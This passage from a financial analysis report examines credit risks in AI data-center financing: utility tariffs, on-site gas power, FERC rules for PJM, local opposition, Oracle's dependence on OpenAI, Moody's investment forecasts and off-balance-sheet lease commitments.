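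Moody's called the approval "credit positive" for AEP Ohio's parent, American Electric Power, six days after the decision. Microsoft, Google and Amazon's data-center business had backed a rival settlement. The commission sided with the utility because it thought data centers carried "industry-wide risks" that other customers did not, according to its order as quoted by EPRI, a power-industry research institute. A slump in AI could lead many data centers to cut back at the same time.

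The tariff has already discouraged speculative requests. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) found that the tariff cut requested capacity from more than 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers sometimes ask several utilities for power for a single project, and they are less likely to do so when each request costs money.

The protection is still incomplete. A 12-year contract covers less than a third of a power line's 40-year life. Ohio's utilities deliver electricity but mostly do not own power plants, so the tariff does little for the companies that build plants to meet the new demand. The utility company NiSource planned such plants in Indiana, and Moody's wrote in October 2025 that special provisions for the company's return reduced the risk of building them outside the assets that ordinary customers pay for. If a customer goes bankrupt, its contract is worth little beyond the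 collateral. Daniel Farris, a lawyer who works on data-center and energy contracts, told Utility Dive that there were "reasonable concerns" about how closely chipmakers, cloud companies and their customers depend on one another's investments.

Demand forecasts can also change faster than construction plans. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, November 2026) reported that PJM, which runs the largest US power grid, might need to buy only 630 megawatts of extra supply instead of 6,800, because utilities had lowered their demand forecasts for large customers. PJM learned this before buying the power, which fits Moody's view that utilities and grid operators have time to adapt. A utility halfway through building a plant would have had fewer choices. Manzi and colleagues expect electric cars, heating and manufacturing to use any surplus, and Fitch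 Ratings argues in *US Public Power Planning Key to Absorbing Data Center Load Growth* (2026) that data-center demand is not inherently bad for the credit of city-owned and cooperative utilities if the utilities plan well. Both arguments apply better to a large utility than to a small one whose sales depend on a single campus.

### Power plants beside the data center

A developer who cannot wait for the utility to upgrade distant lines and substations can generate electricity on the site, so the tenant can move in sooner. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power because the electricity does not pass through the utility's meter. New on-site projects in the US rely mostly on natural gas. Some developers plan to use the plant only until the site is connected to the grid.

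On-site generation may save developers less time than they hope. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found in its April 2026 analysis that orders for gas turbines had jumped 70% in 2025 and that manufacturers were struggling to keep up. About a fifth of the US projects with on-site gas had started clearing land or building. The IEA concludes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that on-site generation is not clearly a faster way to power data centers at scale. The agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site generation worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States.

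On-site power also needs spare capacity. When a plant on the grid breaks down, hundreds of others can make up the difference, but an isolated data center must keep its own reserve for breakdowns, maintenance and unexpected increases in demand. AI computers make this harder because their power use can swing by more than half of capacity within a second. The IEA estimates that developers need to build 30% to 70% more generation than the data center uses.

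A site that draws 90 megawatts therefore needs 117 to 153 megawatts of generation. If gas plants cost $2 million per megawatt, an assumption for this example, the developer spends $234 million to $306 million, including $54 million to $126 million for the reserve. The whole project then costs about a quarter to a third more than the $1 billion building alone. Opening two years sooner saves the SPV $84 million in interest that would have accrued while it had no rent, and the plant replaces electricity that someone would have bought from the utility. But the tenant gains the most from an early start because it can begin selling computing sooner. A lender will therefore want the tenant to pay for the plant through the rent or a separate power contract.

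When a data center has its own gas plant, the lender also takes on the risks of a power project. The builders may finish the data center but not the plant. Gas prices may rise, which leaves less money for debt payments if the contract does not pass fuel costs to the tenant. Once the grid connection arrives, the owner may still owe money on a plant it no longer needs. BloombergNEF expects many supposedly temporary plants to keep running because closing them would make no economic sense. That would increase emissions but preserve some of the plants' value for lenders.

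Moody's expects many gas plants to be built near gas fields, in places such as the Permian Basin in Texas and the shale fields of Pennsylvania and Ohio. A developer who builds a data center near the gas gets power sooner but may end up with one that few other tenants want.

### The FERC order to PJM

Other developers build next to an existing power plant that also supplies the grid. They still use the grid for backup. In PJM's territory, which has more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., the rules did not make clear what service these developers receive or what they pay for it.

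On 18 December 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between US states, ordered PJM to write new ones. Its order blamed "significant delays" in connecting power plants and large customers for the interest in such sites, according to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*. FERC told PJM to offer a choice of four services:

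- **Network service**, under which PJM plans the grid to meet the data center's full needs.
- **Interim non-firm service**, for a data center that has asked for network service but is waiting for grid upgrades. It can draw power in the meantime, but PJM may interrupt the supply.
- **Firm contract demand**, under which the data center reserves a limited amount of power from the grid and covers the rest itself.
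- **Non-firm contract demand**, which has a similar limit but allows interruptions.

The interim service could do the most to prevent missed debt payments. In the example, a tenant willing to accept interruptions might move in when the building is finished instead of two years later. The tenant would need backup generators or computing jobs that it can pause. If the lease promised uninterrupted power, the landlord would be responsible for every interruption.

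Moody's expected the order to encourage independent power producers, which unlike utilities have no captive customers, to invest more in the region. The effect on data-center developers was less certain because FERC left the prices and conditions of the two contract-demand services to a further proceeding. FERC also found PJM's existing rules for behind-the-meter generation unreasonable and required new ones, so a lender to a new project could not assume that the old terms would last. There would be a transition period, and some existing contracts would be exempt.

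The uncertainty continued through 2026. In June, FERC told regional grid operators to fix their rules for data centers (Sorg and Paullin, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, 2026). On 9 October, it rejected most of a PJM plan for connecting large customers, including an interim service and rules for customers that bring their own new generating capacity (Utility Dive, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). In November, PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Eleven months after the order, developers in the region still did not have settled rules to use in a financing plan.

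### Local opposition and the November 2026 votes

A project with a tenant and a source of power may still fail to get permission to build. In a Gallup poll in early March 2026, seven in ten people opposed building an AI data center in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers* (2026). Moody's had noted in January that opposition was growing because of electricity bills and water use.

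In June 2026 Moody's examined what this meant for governments, which also borrow money and have credit ratings. Bubny summarizes the research in *Data Center Growth Heightens Credit Risks for Governments*. Data centers can bring new revenue, particularly to rural areas with little other development, but they need a lot of electricity and water. If a town borrows to enlarge its water system and gives the data center a tax break, it may collect too little to repay the debt. Moody's therefore said governments would benefit only if tax incentives didn't cancel out the new revenue. In April, S&P's analysts raised the related concern that a city relying on one industry for much of its tax income suffers when that industry does, as reported in the Phoenix Business Journal's *Rapid data center expansion could strain city budgets, create credit risk* (2026).

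About two dozen of the 38 states with tax incentives for data centers were considering cutting them in 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (2026). At least 14 states had considered temporary statewide bans on construction. Moody's saw some benefit in such bans because they give governments time to work out the effects and write better policies. It also predicted that developers would move to places with fewer restrictions, and named Michigan and West Virginia as states that had recently passed incentives.

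None of the state bans had taken effect by mid-June, according to ION Analytics. The legislatures of Maine and Vermont passed bills, but their governors vetoed them. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, said she would have signed hers if it had exempted a project at a former paper mill in Jay, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. On 4 June, New York lawmakers approved a one-year halt to environmental permits for large data centers, subject to the governor's signature, according to the National Law Review's *States Reconsider Data Center Incentives and Permitting*.

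Voters went further than the governors on 3 November 2026, siding against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

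Two weeks later the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that the midterm elections had put 191 gigawatts of planned data-center capacity at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Developers would probably never have built much of that capacity, since the whole world adds 205 gigawatts of AI capacity between 2025 and 2030 in the highest of McKinsey's scenarios. Utilities are still at risk if they have started building for the projects that were going ahead.

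If new data-center construction is banned, a developer that has bought land and paid for grid studies can lose that money, and anyone who lent against the site can lose money too. A lender to a finished data center nearby may benefit, because the ban keeps out new competitors.

### Can a shortage of power protect lenders?

If developers cannot connect new data centers to the electricity grid, they cannot build a large surplus, and existing buildings keep their tenants. Moody's accepted part of this argument in its May 2025 report on REITs.

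The IEA's figures give it some support. The agency's central projection has hardly changed despite record investment, and in April 2026 the agency said bottlenecks had made faster near-term growth less likely. Its figures differ somewhat from the IEA figures Moody's used in the January outlook.

| Data centers' electricity use worldwide, terawatt-hours | Moody's January 2026 outlook | IEA, April 2026 | IEA, November 2026 |
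|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 436 | About 415 | |
| 2025 | 525 (estimate) | 485 | |
| 2026 | About 600 (projection) | | |
| 2030 | | 950 | 1,000 |

The November projection comes from the *World Energy Outlook* and assumes governments' stated policies, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. The April figure for 2024 is derived from the 17% growth in 2025 reported in the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA's figure of 485 terawatt-hours for 2025 is 8% below the estimate Moody's used. The difference of 40 terawatt-hours would power about 50 of the hypothetical 90-megawatt buildings at full load all year.

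The IEA found that growth in 2025 matched its projections, and the two sets of figures already differed for 2024, so demand did not suddenly weaken. Reaching 600 terawatt-hours in 2026 from the lower base would require 24% growth, compared with the 14% in Moody's outlook. The November projection implies growth of about 16% a year to 2030, so Moody's forecast of double-digit growth still holds even if its level for 2026 looks too high.

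Moody's also cited rising rents for large hyperscale leases in Northern Virginia, which went from $110–$150 per kilowatt a month in 2024 to $130–$190 in 2025, though it attributed part of the increase to higher construction costs.

The power shortage keeps competitors away, but a construction lender doesn't benefit from this until its own project has power. The shortage also delays the project's first rent payment. Developers respond by moving to remote sites or building their own power plants, which adds to the lender's risks. Scarcity limits total construction but doesn't ensure that the projects that go ahead are good ones.

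The power shortage may also stop protecting landlords before their longest leases end, because competitors may find power much easier to get by then. The IEA says growth could speed up after 2030, as investment relieves the bottlenecks in energy equipment and chips. A gas plant that a utility began planning in 2026 would open around 2032 on the six-year schedule that Manzi and colleagues give. Landlords whose tenants decide on renewal around 2030 might still benefit from the shortage.

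## Larger contracts and dependence on few customers, September 2025 to January 2026

While power is scarce, tenants have good reason to keep their data centers, but they may still be unable to pay the rent. From September 2025, Moody's paid more attention to the finances of companies that lease data centers. A few of these companies had begun to sign contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

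### Oracle's contracts with OpenAI

In September 2025, Oracle predicted that customers' orders for its cloud computing would pass $500 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported soon afterward that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had agreed to buy $300 billion of that computing over about five years. Within days, Moody's commented on $300 billion of new AI contracts at Oracle without naming the customers, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail (2025). Because the totals match, most of the money was probably to come from OpenAI.

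In the summary of its comment, Moody's (2025) wrote of "tremendous potential" but expected extremely high costs and possibly a long period of high debt and negative cash flow. Oracle has to pay for chips and buildings before OpenAI pays for the computing. The contract averages about $60 billion a year, and OpenAI's annualized revenue was then $12 billion, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI could pay only if its sales grew several times over or investors kept funding it.

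Moody's analysts called Oracle's data-center program "one of, if not the world's largest, project financing." Moody's named counterparty risk as a main concern because Oracle's lenders depend on OpenAI, much as project-finance lenders often depend on a single customer.

Oracle's bondholders have a claim on the whole company, including a profitable software business, while a lender to an SPV can turn only to the building and its lease. But the SPV's lease may last as long as its loan, whereas Oracle leases data centers for 15 to 19 years and sells computing to customers for up to five. In *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, Ranganathan quotes the S&P analyst Andrew Chang calling this mismatch an "absolutely key risk". If OpenAI left after five years, Oracle could owe another ten years or more of rent on unused capacity.

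S&P expects cloud infrastructure to grow from 27% of Oracle's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026 to almost 60% two years later, according to PPC Land. Software would then be a smaller part of the company, and the comparison with project finance would fit Oracle better than it did in 2025.

OpenAI's share of Oracle's order book has fallen since the deal. Oracle had $455 billion of contracted but undelivered business in September 2025, so a $300 billion contract would have been about two-thirds of it. By mid-2026 the total was $638 billion, and OpenAI accounted for roughly half. The Decoder reported S&P's warning that Oracle could not fill the data centers if OpenAI collapsed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own work and have more money in reserve, although S&P thought OpenAI's failure would hurt them badly too.

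Rating agencies have few ways to judge how likely that is. David Tsui, who leads S&P's technology ratings, told The Information that "we don't see anything that goes on inside" OpenAI, which is privately held.

### Oracle's credit rating

Moody's took no rating action over the contracts. It had already changed Oracle's outlook to negative in July 2025, and its September comment repeated risks it had described then. Oracle's debt problem also predates the AI boom, as the table shows. EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) is a rough measure of the cash a business produces.

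| Date | Rating or comment | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Moody's and Fitch both downgrade Oracle | Oracle sells $15 billion of bonds |
| July 2025 | Moody's keeps the rating at Baa2 but changes the outlook from stable to negative | Adjusted debt exceeds four times EBITDA, and free cash flow for the year to May is minus $5.1 billion |
| September 2025 | Moody's comments on the new contracts without changing the rating | Moody's expects debt to grow faster than EBITDA at first |
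| February 2026 | Moody's explains its negative outlook | Debt could temporarily approach five times EBITDA |
| 9 July 2026 | S&P downgrades Oracle from BBB to BBB- | Oracle is spending heavily on AI infrastructure |
| 2 November 2026 | Moody's affirms Baa2 and keeps the outlook negative | Free cash flow for the year to August is minus $35 billion |

The 2021 entry comes from The Star's *Oracle sells US$15bil of debt, drawing two credit rating cuts* (2021), and the July 2025 figures come from *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion*. The latest action appears in a Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026). In that action, Moody's said Oracle's AI program, including chips and leased buildings, might cost more than $500 billion. It kept the outlook negative because of that spending, uncertainty about how Oracle would finance it, and the company's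 reliance on OpenAI.

Moody's Baa2 rating is two steps above junk, and S&P's BBB- is one step above. Chang expects Oracle's debt to peak at 4.4 times EBITDA by S&P's measure, and told Ranganathan that S&P could downgrade the company again if the ratio stayed above 4.5. If EBITDA at the peak were a little over 2% lower than he expects, the ratio would exceed 4.5.

A downgrade would affect more than Oracle's own bonds. The terms of $14 billion of debt for a data-center campus in Michigan and the interest on a $10 billion credit line are linked to Oracle's rating. Oracle has also warned that a lower rating could change the terms of its leases.

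Investors have alternated between confidence and alarm. Early in 2026, Oracle announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by selling debt and shares, with a single bond deal to cover its borrowing, according to Fortune (2026). Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) reported that the $25 billion bond sale drew record demand. By August, Oracle's share price had halved since June, and its bonds yielded 7% to 8%, which is more typical of junk bonds.

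In November Oracle raised another $20 billion, about half of it from new shares, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle taps investors for US$20B to finance AI expansion* (2026). The notes carry interest of 7% to 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). On $10 billion of notes, the interest is $700 million to $865 million a year. Bond investors were therefore more pessimistic than Moody's, though Oracle could still borrow. Oracle told Moody's that this money and its existing cash would be enough until the AI business could pay for its own growth in fiscal 2029.

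### The $3 trillion forecast

Oracle is one of six US companies behind the forecast in Moody's outlook of 12 January 2026, which put data-center investment at at least $3 trillion from 2026 to 2030. Like the January 2025 forecast, it covers computing equipment, data centers and new power plants. It excludes power transmission lines.

To estimate the cost of the power plants, Moody's used US construction costs and assumed that new combined-cycle gas plants would meet half of the additional demand for electricity. These plants use the waste heat from a gas turbine to generate more power.

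Applying US costs worldwide may make the forecast too high, as Moody's acknowledged, because half of the growth in demand is in the Asia-Pacific region, where building is cheaper. At US costs, that half would account for about $1.5 trillion, but Moody's outlook puts the region's needs at no more than $900 billion. Using the regional figure would cut the world total to roughly $2.4 trillion. The real difference is probably smaller, because the $900 billion seems to leave out data centers that companies run for themselves, which make up more than a third of the region's capacity.

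Moody's forecast of at least $3 trillion in investment from 2026 to 2030 may also be too low. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave invested about $400 billion in 2025, and Moody's expected them to invest $500 billion in 2026 and $600 billion in 2027. If these six companies then held their spending steady until 2030, they would spend $2.9 trillion over the five years, leaving only $100 billion of the forecast for every other company. The forecast averages $600 billion a year, and the scale on Moody's chart of yearly investment ends at $800 billion.

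| Date of forecast | Total | Average per year | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | More than $2 trillion over five years | $400 billion | The whole supply chain |
| January 2025 | About $2.5 trillion through 2028 | $625 billion if the period starts in 2025 | Servers, data centers and new power capacity, if nothing held up construction |
| May 2025 | Possibly more than $2 trillion over four years | $500 billion | No breakdown in the podcast notes |
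| January 2026 | At least $3 trillion over five years | $600 billion | Servers, data centers and new power plants, without transmission |

The yearly average rose by half from the first $2 trillion forecast and by a fifth from the second. It did not rise from the January 2025 outlook, which has the most similar scope. So part of the increase from $2 trillion to $3 trillion comes from counting different things over different periods.

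Medina was confident that the world would use the capacity, but he was unsure when. He told Insurance Journal that it "will be needed at some point in the next 10 years or so." That forecast could still hold if demand came a few years late, but an SPV with an empty building could run out of cash within months.

### Full buildings and few tenants

Pre-leasing protects the SPV from that uncertainty as long as the tenant can pay. Moody's concluded that pre-leasing to large technology companies limited the risk of empty space but made lenders more dependent on a few tenants. It made an exception for China, where supply and demand were out of balance and it thought overbuilding might be a concern.

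Suppose a bank lends to ten data centers and each tenant has a 2% chance of failing in a given year. With ten unrelated tenants, the bank has an 18% chance of at least one failure, but it will probably involve only a tenth of its loans. If a single company leases all ten buildings, the chance of any failure is 2%, but all the loans go bad together. The average loss is the same in both cases, but one failure can ruin the bank only if all ten buildings share a tenant.

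Some of the large companies on the leases are renting for AI start-ups. Start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic usually need a financially stronger partner to obtain computing capacity. Moody's expected large technology companies to keep supporting long leases on new hyperscale data centers even when a start-up would be the main user, as Capacity's *Data centre investments could reach $3tn in five years* (2026) also reported.

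Suppose Oracle leases the hypothetical $1 billion building for 15 years and sells all its computing to OpenAI, which stops paying after year 5.

1. Oracle loses its income from the building but still owes the SPV $100 million a year.
2. Oracle looks for other customers. It may find few, because OpenAI has abandoned other data centers at the same time.
3. As long as Oracle can pay the rent from its other businesses, the SPV and its lender lose nothing.
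4. If Oracle fails too, the lender is still owed $530 million, even though the SPV has been repaying the loan on the fastest of the three schedules. It must find a tenant or a buyer in a market full of empty buildings.

The lender's safety therefore depends on which large company signed the lease. Microsoft, which Moody's rates Aaa, could pay for many idle buildings. Moody's wrote that most of the financing for OpenAI's data centers was supported by long leases with a hyperscaler, increasingly Oracle, which Moody's rates eight steps below Microsoft. It described OpenAI's growing presence as an increasing credit risk that would depend on OpenAI's success.

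Some investors may already have been worried about this. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl had pulled out of a $10 billion Oracle data center for OpenAI because of Oracle's spending and debt. Blue Owl told Reuters that its decision had nothing to do with Oracle's debt.

### Why more loans end with the first lease

According to Moody's, long-term investors prefer loans whose repayment does not depend on a lease renewal because they want predictable income. Developers who agree to repay the full loan during the first lease can borrow from more of these investors, including infrastructure funds that focus on investment-grade debt.

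A longer lease lets the developer repay its loan in full with smaller yearly payments. The hypothetical SPV needs $72 million a year to clear its $700 million loan in 15 years, but only $61 million if the lease and the loan both last 20. The developer then keeps $39 million of the yearly rent instead of $28 million. As projects become larger and more expensive, developers have more reason to ask for longer leases. Construction Dive reported that this kind of loan was helping them go ahead with costly projects.

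With the longer lease, the lender no longer has to worry about renewal, but it has more money at stake if the tenant fails in the second decade. After ten years the SPV still owes $449 million on the 20-year loan, compared with $304 million on the 15-year loan.

Moody's gave a reason to think many tenants would renew anyway. Rents in data-center leases typically rise by 2% to 3.5% a year, while newer buildings cost more to build and so have higher rents. A tenant that moved in between 2025 and 2027 should therefore find it cheaper to renew than to move into a building completed later. This is a good argument as long as construction costs keep rising. If they fall, or if new chips no longer suit the old building, the low rent may not be enough to keep the tenant.

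Lease renewal is least certain for buildings in remote places, including many that cryptocurrency miners are converting to AI. The miners already have grid connections, so they can offer power sooner than most developers. But Moody's warned that cheap power might not keep tenants there for the long term. It expected miners to receive more loans with features that protect lenders, yet it rated three such borrowers, WULF Compute, Cipher Compute and Flash Compute, at Ba2 or Ba3, which are below investment grade. The protections do not raise a project to investment grade if its tenant is weak or its owner has little experience.

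### A 40% fall in AI shares

In January 2026 a Moody's team led by analyst Vincent Gusdorf published a scenario in which investors lose confidence in the whole AI industry at once and AI-related companies lose 40% of their market value. The team assumed this fall in order to trace how losses would spread, and Moody's gave no probability for it. The team did not claim that AI shares were in a bubble, according to Bloomberg's *AI ‘Contagion Channels’ Show Huge Economic Risk If Bubble Bursts* (2026).

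Moody's repeated this point when it included a fall in AI shares in *Six risks that could threaten credit in 2026* (2026). Moody's did not consider any of the six scenarios the most likely outcome. It expected slow but stable economic growth and fewer defaults.

Gusdorf's team named several possible triggers: disappointing earnings at a leading AI company, evidence that AI was not making businesses more productive, and investor doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic would ever generate much cash. These AI developers would suffer first because they need constant new funding. Microsoft and Alphabet would be much safer and might buy struggling start-ups cheaply. According to Investment Executive, Moody's thought long contracts and steady demand for AI would soften the effect on data-center owners.

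Banks rarely lend directly to AI start-ups, but they lend to the private credit funds that do. If a fund owns $100 million of loans and has borrowed $60 million from a bank, the fund's investors absorb the first $40 million of losses, so the bank would lose money only in a severe collapse. Banks would also earn less from managing clients' wealth and from arranging mergers and share sales.

Private loans seldom trade, so they have no daily market price, and the fund's investors might not learn of their losses until they tried to withdraw their money. If a fund lets investors withdraw 5% of its assets each quarter and the owners of 20% ask for their money at once, the last of them wait a year. ThinkAdvisor quotes Moody's warning that funds might suspend withdrawals, and that collateral "may have lost substantial value" by the time withdrawals resumed.

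Insurers would be exposed too. According to Moody's, whose broad definition of private credit includes commercial mortgages, it made up around 36% of US insurers' investments and 13% of European insurers' in 2024. Most of that money is unrelated to AI, but losses on AI loans could make investors more cautious about other private credit.

Many pension funds now track a stock index instead of choosing shares, so technology companies become a larger part of their holdings as those companies' share prices rise. If a fund has half its money in shares and AI-related companies make up 30% of those shares, a 40% fall in the AI-related shares costs it 6% of its assets. The fund may have further losses on its private investments, which many pension funds have increased in search of higher returns.

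People who own shares would feel poorer and spend less, especially on luxury goods, expensive homes and travel. In its report on the six risks, Moody's expected the effect on total consumer spending to be limited because households spend only 11% of their disposable income on debt payments. Layoffs at companies trying to cut costs could weaken spending further.

Fitch studied a harsher case, in which the whole US stock market falls by 35% within six months and other stock markets fall by 15%. The United States would enter a recession and its economy would shrink by 0.6% in 2027, according to Investment Executive's *Global economy vulnerable to market correction*. The two agencies disagree less than they seem to, because Fitch assumed a larger fall in the market. If AI-related companies made up 40% of the US market and other shares did not fall, Moody's scenario would lower the whole market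 by 16%, less than half of Fitch's 35%.

Moody's took some comfort from history, since falls in share prices usually cause milder downturns than collapses in credit or property. In slides for its *2026 AI Outlook* (2025), it compared the AI boom more to past industrial bubbles than to financial ones. But data centers are property, and developers borrow heavily to build them, so the boom also has something in common with credit and property bubbles. US companies issued 26% more bonds in the first half of 2026, according to Fitch figures reported by Carrier Management (2026). That increase made the comparison with a pure stock-market bubble less reassuring than it had been in January.

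Oracle's shares lost more than 40% between June and August 2026, and the company could still borrow in November. This is mild evidence that a fall in share prices alone need not cause defaults. An industry-wide fall would be harder to survive, because investors would have losses everywhere and customers such as OpenAI would also be short of money.

### Circular financing

One concern Gusdorf's team mentioned was the "potential circularity" of deals between AI companies. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy from the supplier. The notes for a Moody's podcast, *Outlooks 2026*, name OpenAI and Microsoft as examples of companies whose deals worried investors.

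Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by 2025. When the companies announced new terms on 28 October that year, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

1. Microsoft invests in OpenAI.
2. OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing.
3. Microsoft reports the payments as revenue and adds OpenAI's future purchases to its order book.
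4. The larger order book helps justify more data centers, and landlords borrow to build some of them.
5. With more computing, OpenAI can grow, which raises the value of Microsoft's stake and helps OpenAI attract more investors.

Sales of this kind can make demand look stronger than it is, because part of the customer's money came from the supplier. That part is small here, since Microsoft's whole $13 billion equals about 5% of the $250 billion contract, and OpenAI had spent much of it before signing. The rest has to come from other investors or people who pay to use OpenAI's products.

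The arrangement also means that Microsoft would lose both an investment and a major customer if OpenAI failed. Other cloud companies share some of this exposure. In December 2025 Moody's expected the order books of five cloud companies to pass $1.6 trillion, triple the level of two years earlier. OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Microsoft, worth $550 billion, would make up about a third of that.

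The reply to these worries is that many people and businesses are paying to use AI. Azure's revenue grew 48% from a year earlier in Microsoft's autumn 2026 results, according to a headline on 东方财富网. That figure includes OpenAI's purchases, so sales by the AI companies themselves are better evidence of demand. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion of annualized revenue by July 2026, by Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

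Revenue on that scale is too large to come mostly from AI companies passing the same money back and forth, but OpenAI may still be unable to afford everything it has ordered. Its Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, equal to 60% of the two companies' combined revenue in July 2026, and it must also pay Microsoft, its other suppliers and its staff.

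## Lease commitments outside the balance sheet, February 2026

Anyone who relies on a tenant's rent needs to know what else that tenant has promised to pay, but most of the rent promised by the largest technology companies is not on their balance sheets. On 23 February 2026, Moody's accounting analysts David Gonzales and Alastair Drake added up the leases of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle and explained why so much of the total does not yet count as a liability.

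Moody's found that at the end of 2025 the five companies had committed to $969 billion of future lease payments for data centers and other property. Of this, $307 billion was for leases already running and $662 billion was for leases that had not yet begun. Commitments for leases not yet begun were $71 billion at the end of 2022 and $231 billion at the end of 2024, so they nearly tripled in 2025.

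### From $662 billion of rent to a smaller debt

Moody's counts leases as borrowing. It adds them to a company's loans and bonds to calculate what it calls adjusted debt, and it will add the new leases when they begin. The $662 billion equals 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt, which implies adjusted debt of about $586 billion. Moody's acknowledged in a footnote that this does not necessarily mean their debt will more than double.

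The $662 billion is undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2045 counts as much as a dollar due next year. Companies disclose the plain sum because they calculate a lease's present value only when the lease begins, using an interest rate from that time. They then record the present value as the liability. It is smaller than the plain sum because it is the amount that would cover all the payments if it were set aside at the start and earned interest.

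The tenant of the hypothetical $1 billion building pays $100 million a year for 15 years, or $1.5 billion. At 5% interest, the present value of those payments is $1.04 billion. If every lease in the $662 billion had the same length and even payments, the leases would add about $458 billion of debt, or 78% of the current total. Discounting reduces the value of shorter leases less, so if they all ran for four years, they would add about $587 billion, or 100% of the current total.

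The leases will begin at different times. Meta (2026) reported in its first-quarter accounts that its lease commitments had grown to $183 billion, with start dates up to 2036. Meanwhile, the companies will be paying off older leases. Moody's expects higher earnings to offset part of the new debt, although it considers the growth and profitability of AI very uncertain.

Gonzales rejected the idea that the companies had hidden the $662 billion. He told Lichtenberg that they had not "avoided a liability through structuring" but had not yet received what they would be paying for. A tenant owes no rent on a building the landlord has not handed over, and some of these buildings may never be finished. The companies also disclose the sums in footnotes. Alphabet, for example, reported that its leases that had not yet begun rose from $23.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $42.6 billion in the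 third.

Moody's was more worried about the loss of flexibility. If business turns bad, a company that leases a data center can't sell it or borrow against it as an owner could, and it still has to pay the rent. Moody's also pointed out that the $969 billion leaves out some payments tenants may well end up making.

### When a promise becomes a liability

Under US accounting rules, a tenant records the present value of the rent for the whole lease term as a liability when it takes control of the building. Until then, the future rent appears only in a footnote. For some data centers now under construction, the tenant will take control two or three years after reporting the commitment.

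The lease term includes a renewal period only if the tenant is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a likelihood of more than 70%. The same test applies to an option to buy the building, and Alphabet's $42.6 billion includes a purchase option that it was reasonably certain to use.

The test caused few problems when leases were longer, because the term companies recorded usually matched how long they expected to earn money from the building. Some first terms are now as short as four years, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026), and renewing may also mean paying for new chips. A company can reasonably say in 2026 that it is less than 70% sure what it will want in 2033.

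The rent from a four-year lease does not repay the debt on most new buildings, so the tenant may offer a residual value guarantee (RVG) to reassure the landlord and its lenders. If the tenant leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed amount, the tenant pays the difference. Otherwise, it owes nothing under the guarantee.

A company normally records a guarantee at fair value when it gives the guarantee, and Moody's adds that value to debt if it is large enough to matter. But if a lease includes a residual value guarantee (RVG), the tenant records a liability for it only if a payment is "probable", which requires both that the tenant will probably leave and that the building will probably be worth less than the guaranteed value. If the tenant instead guaranteed the landlord's loan in a separate contract, it would normally record a liability from the start, even if the lender's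 protection were the same.

The next table applies the rules to a tenant that has given an RVG and expects the building to lose value.

| Chance that the tenant renews | Rent for the renewal period | Payment under the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Counts as a liability | Does not count, because the tenant will probably stay |
| 60% | Does not count, because 60% is below the threshold | Does not count, because the tenant will probably stay |
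| 10% | Does not count | Counts as a liability |

If a tenant is 60% likely to renew its lease, it reports neither the additional rent nor the payment it would owe under the guarantee if it left. The reported liability is therefore smallest when the tenant is least sure what it will do. The tenant will have to make one of these payments unless it leaves and the building has held its value.

Moody's did not accuse anyone of breaking the rules, and it saw little harm in the near term. A guarantee on a building that the tenant has not yet taken over can reasonably be valued at about zero. Moody's was more concerned about later years. If the building loses value, the expected payment rises, but the tenant does not have to publish a new estimate as long as it will probably renew the lease. Investors might learn of the problem only when the tenant decides to leave.

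### Meta's four-year lease on a $27 billion campus

Moody's used Hyperion, Meta's campus in Louisiana, as an example of the problem. In October 2025, Meta moved the project into a joint venture owned 20% by Meta and 80% by funds that Blue Owl manages. The partners expect development to cost about $27 billion. A special-purpose vehicle called Beignet Investor borrowed $27.3 billion to finance it. Fortune (2025) called this the largest private-debt offering ever.

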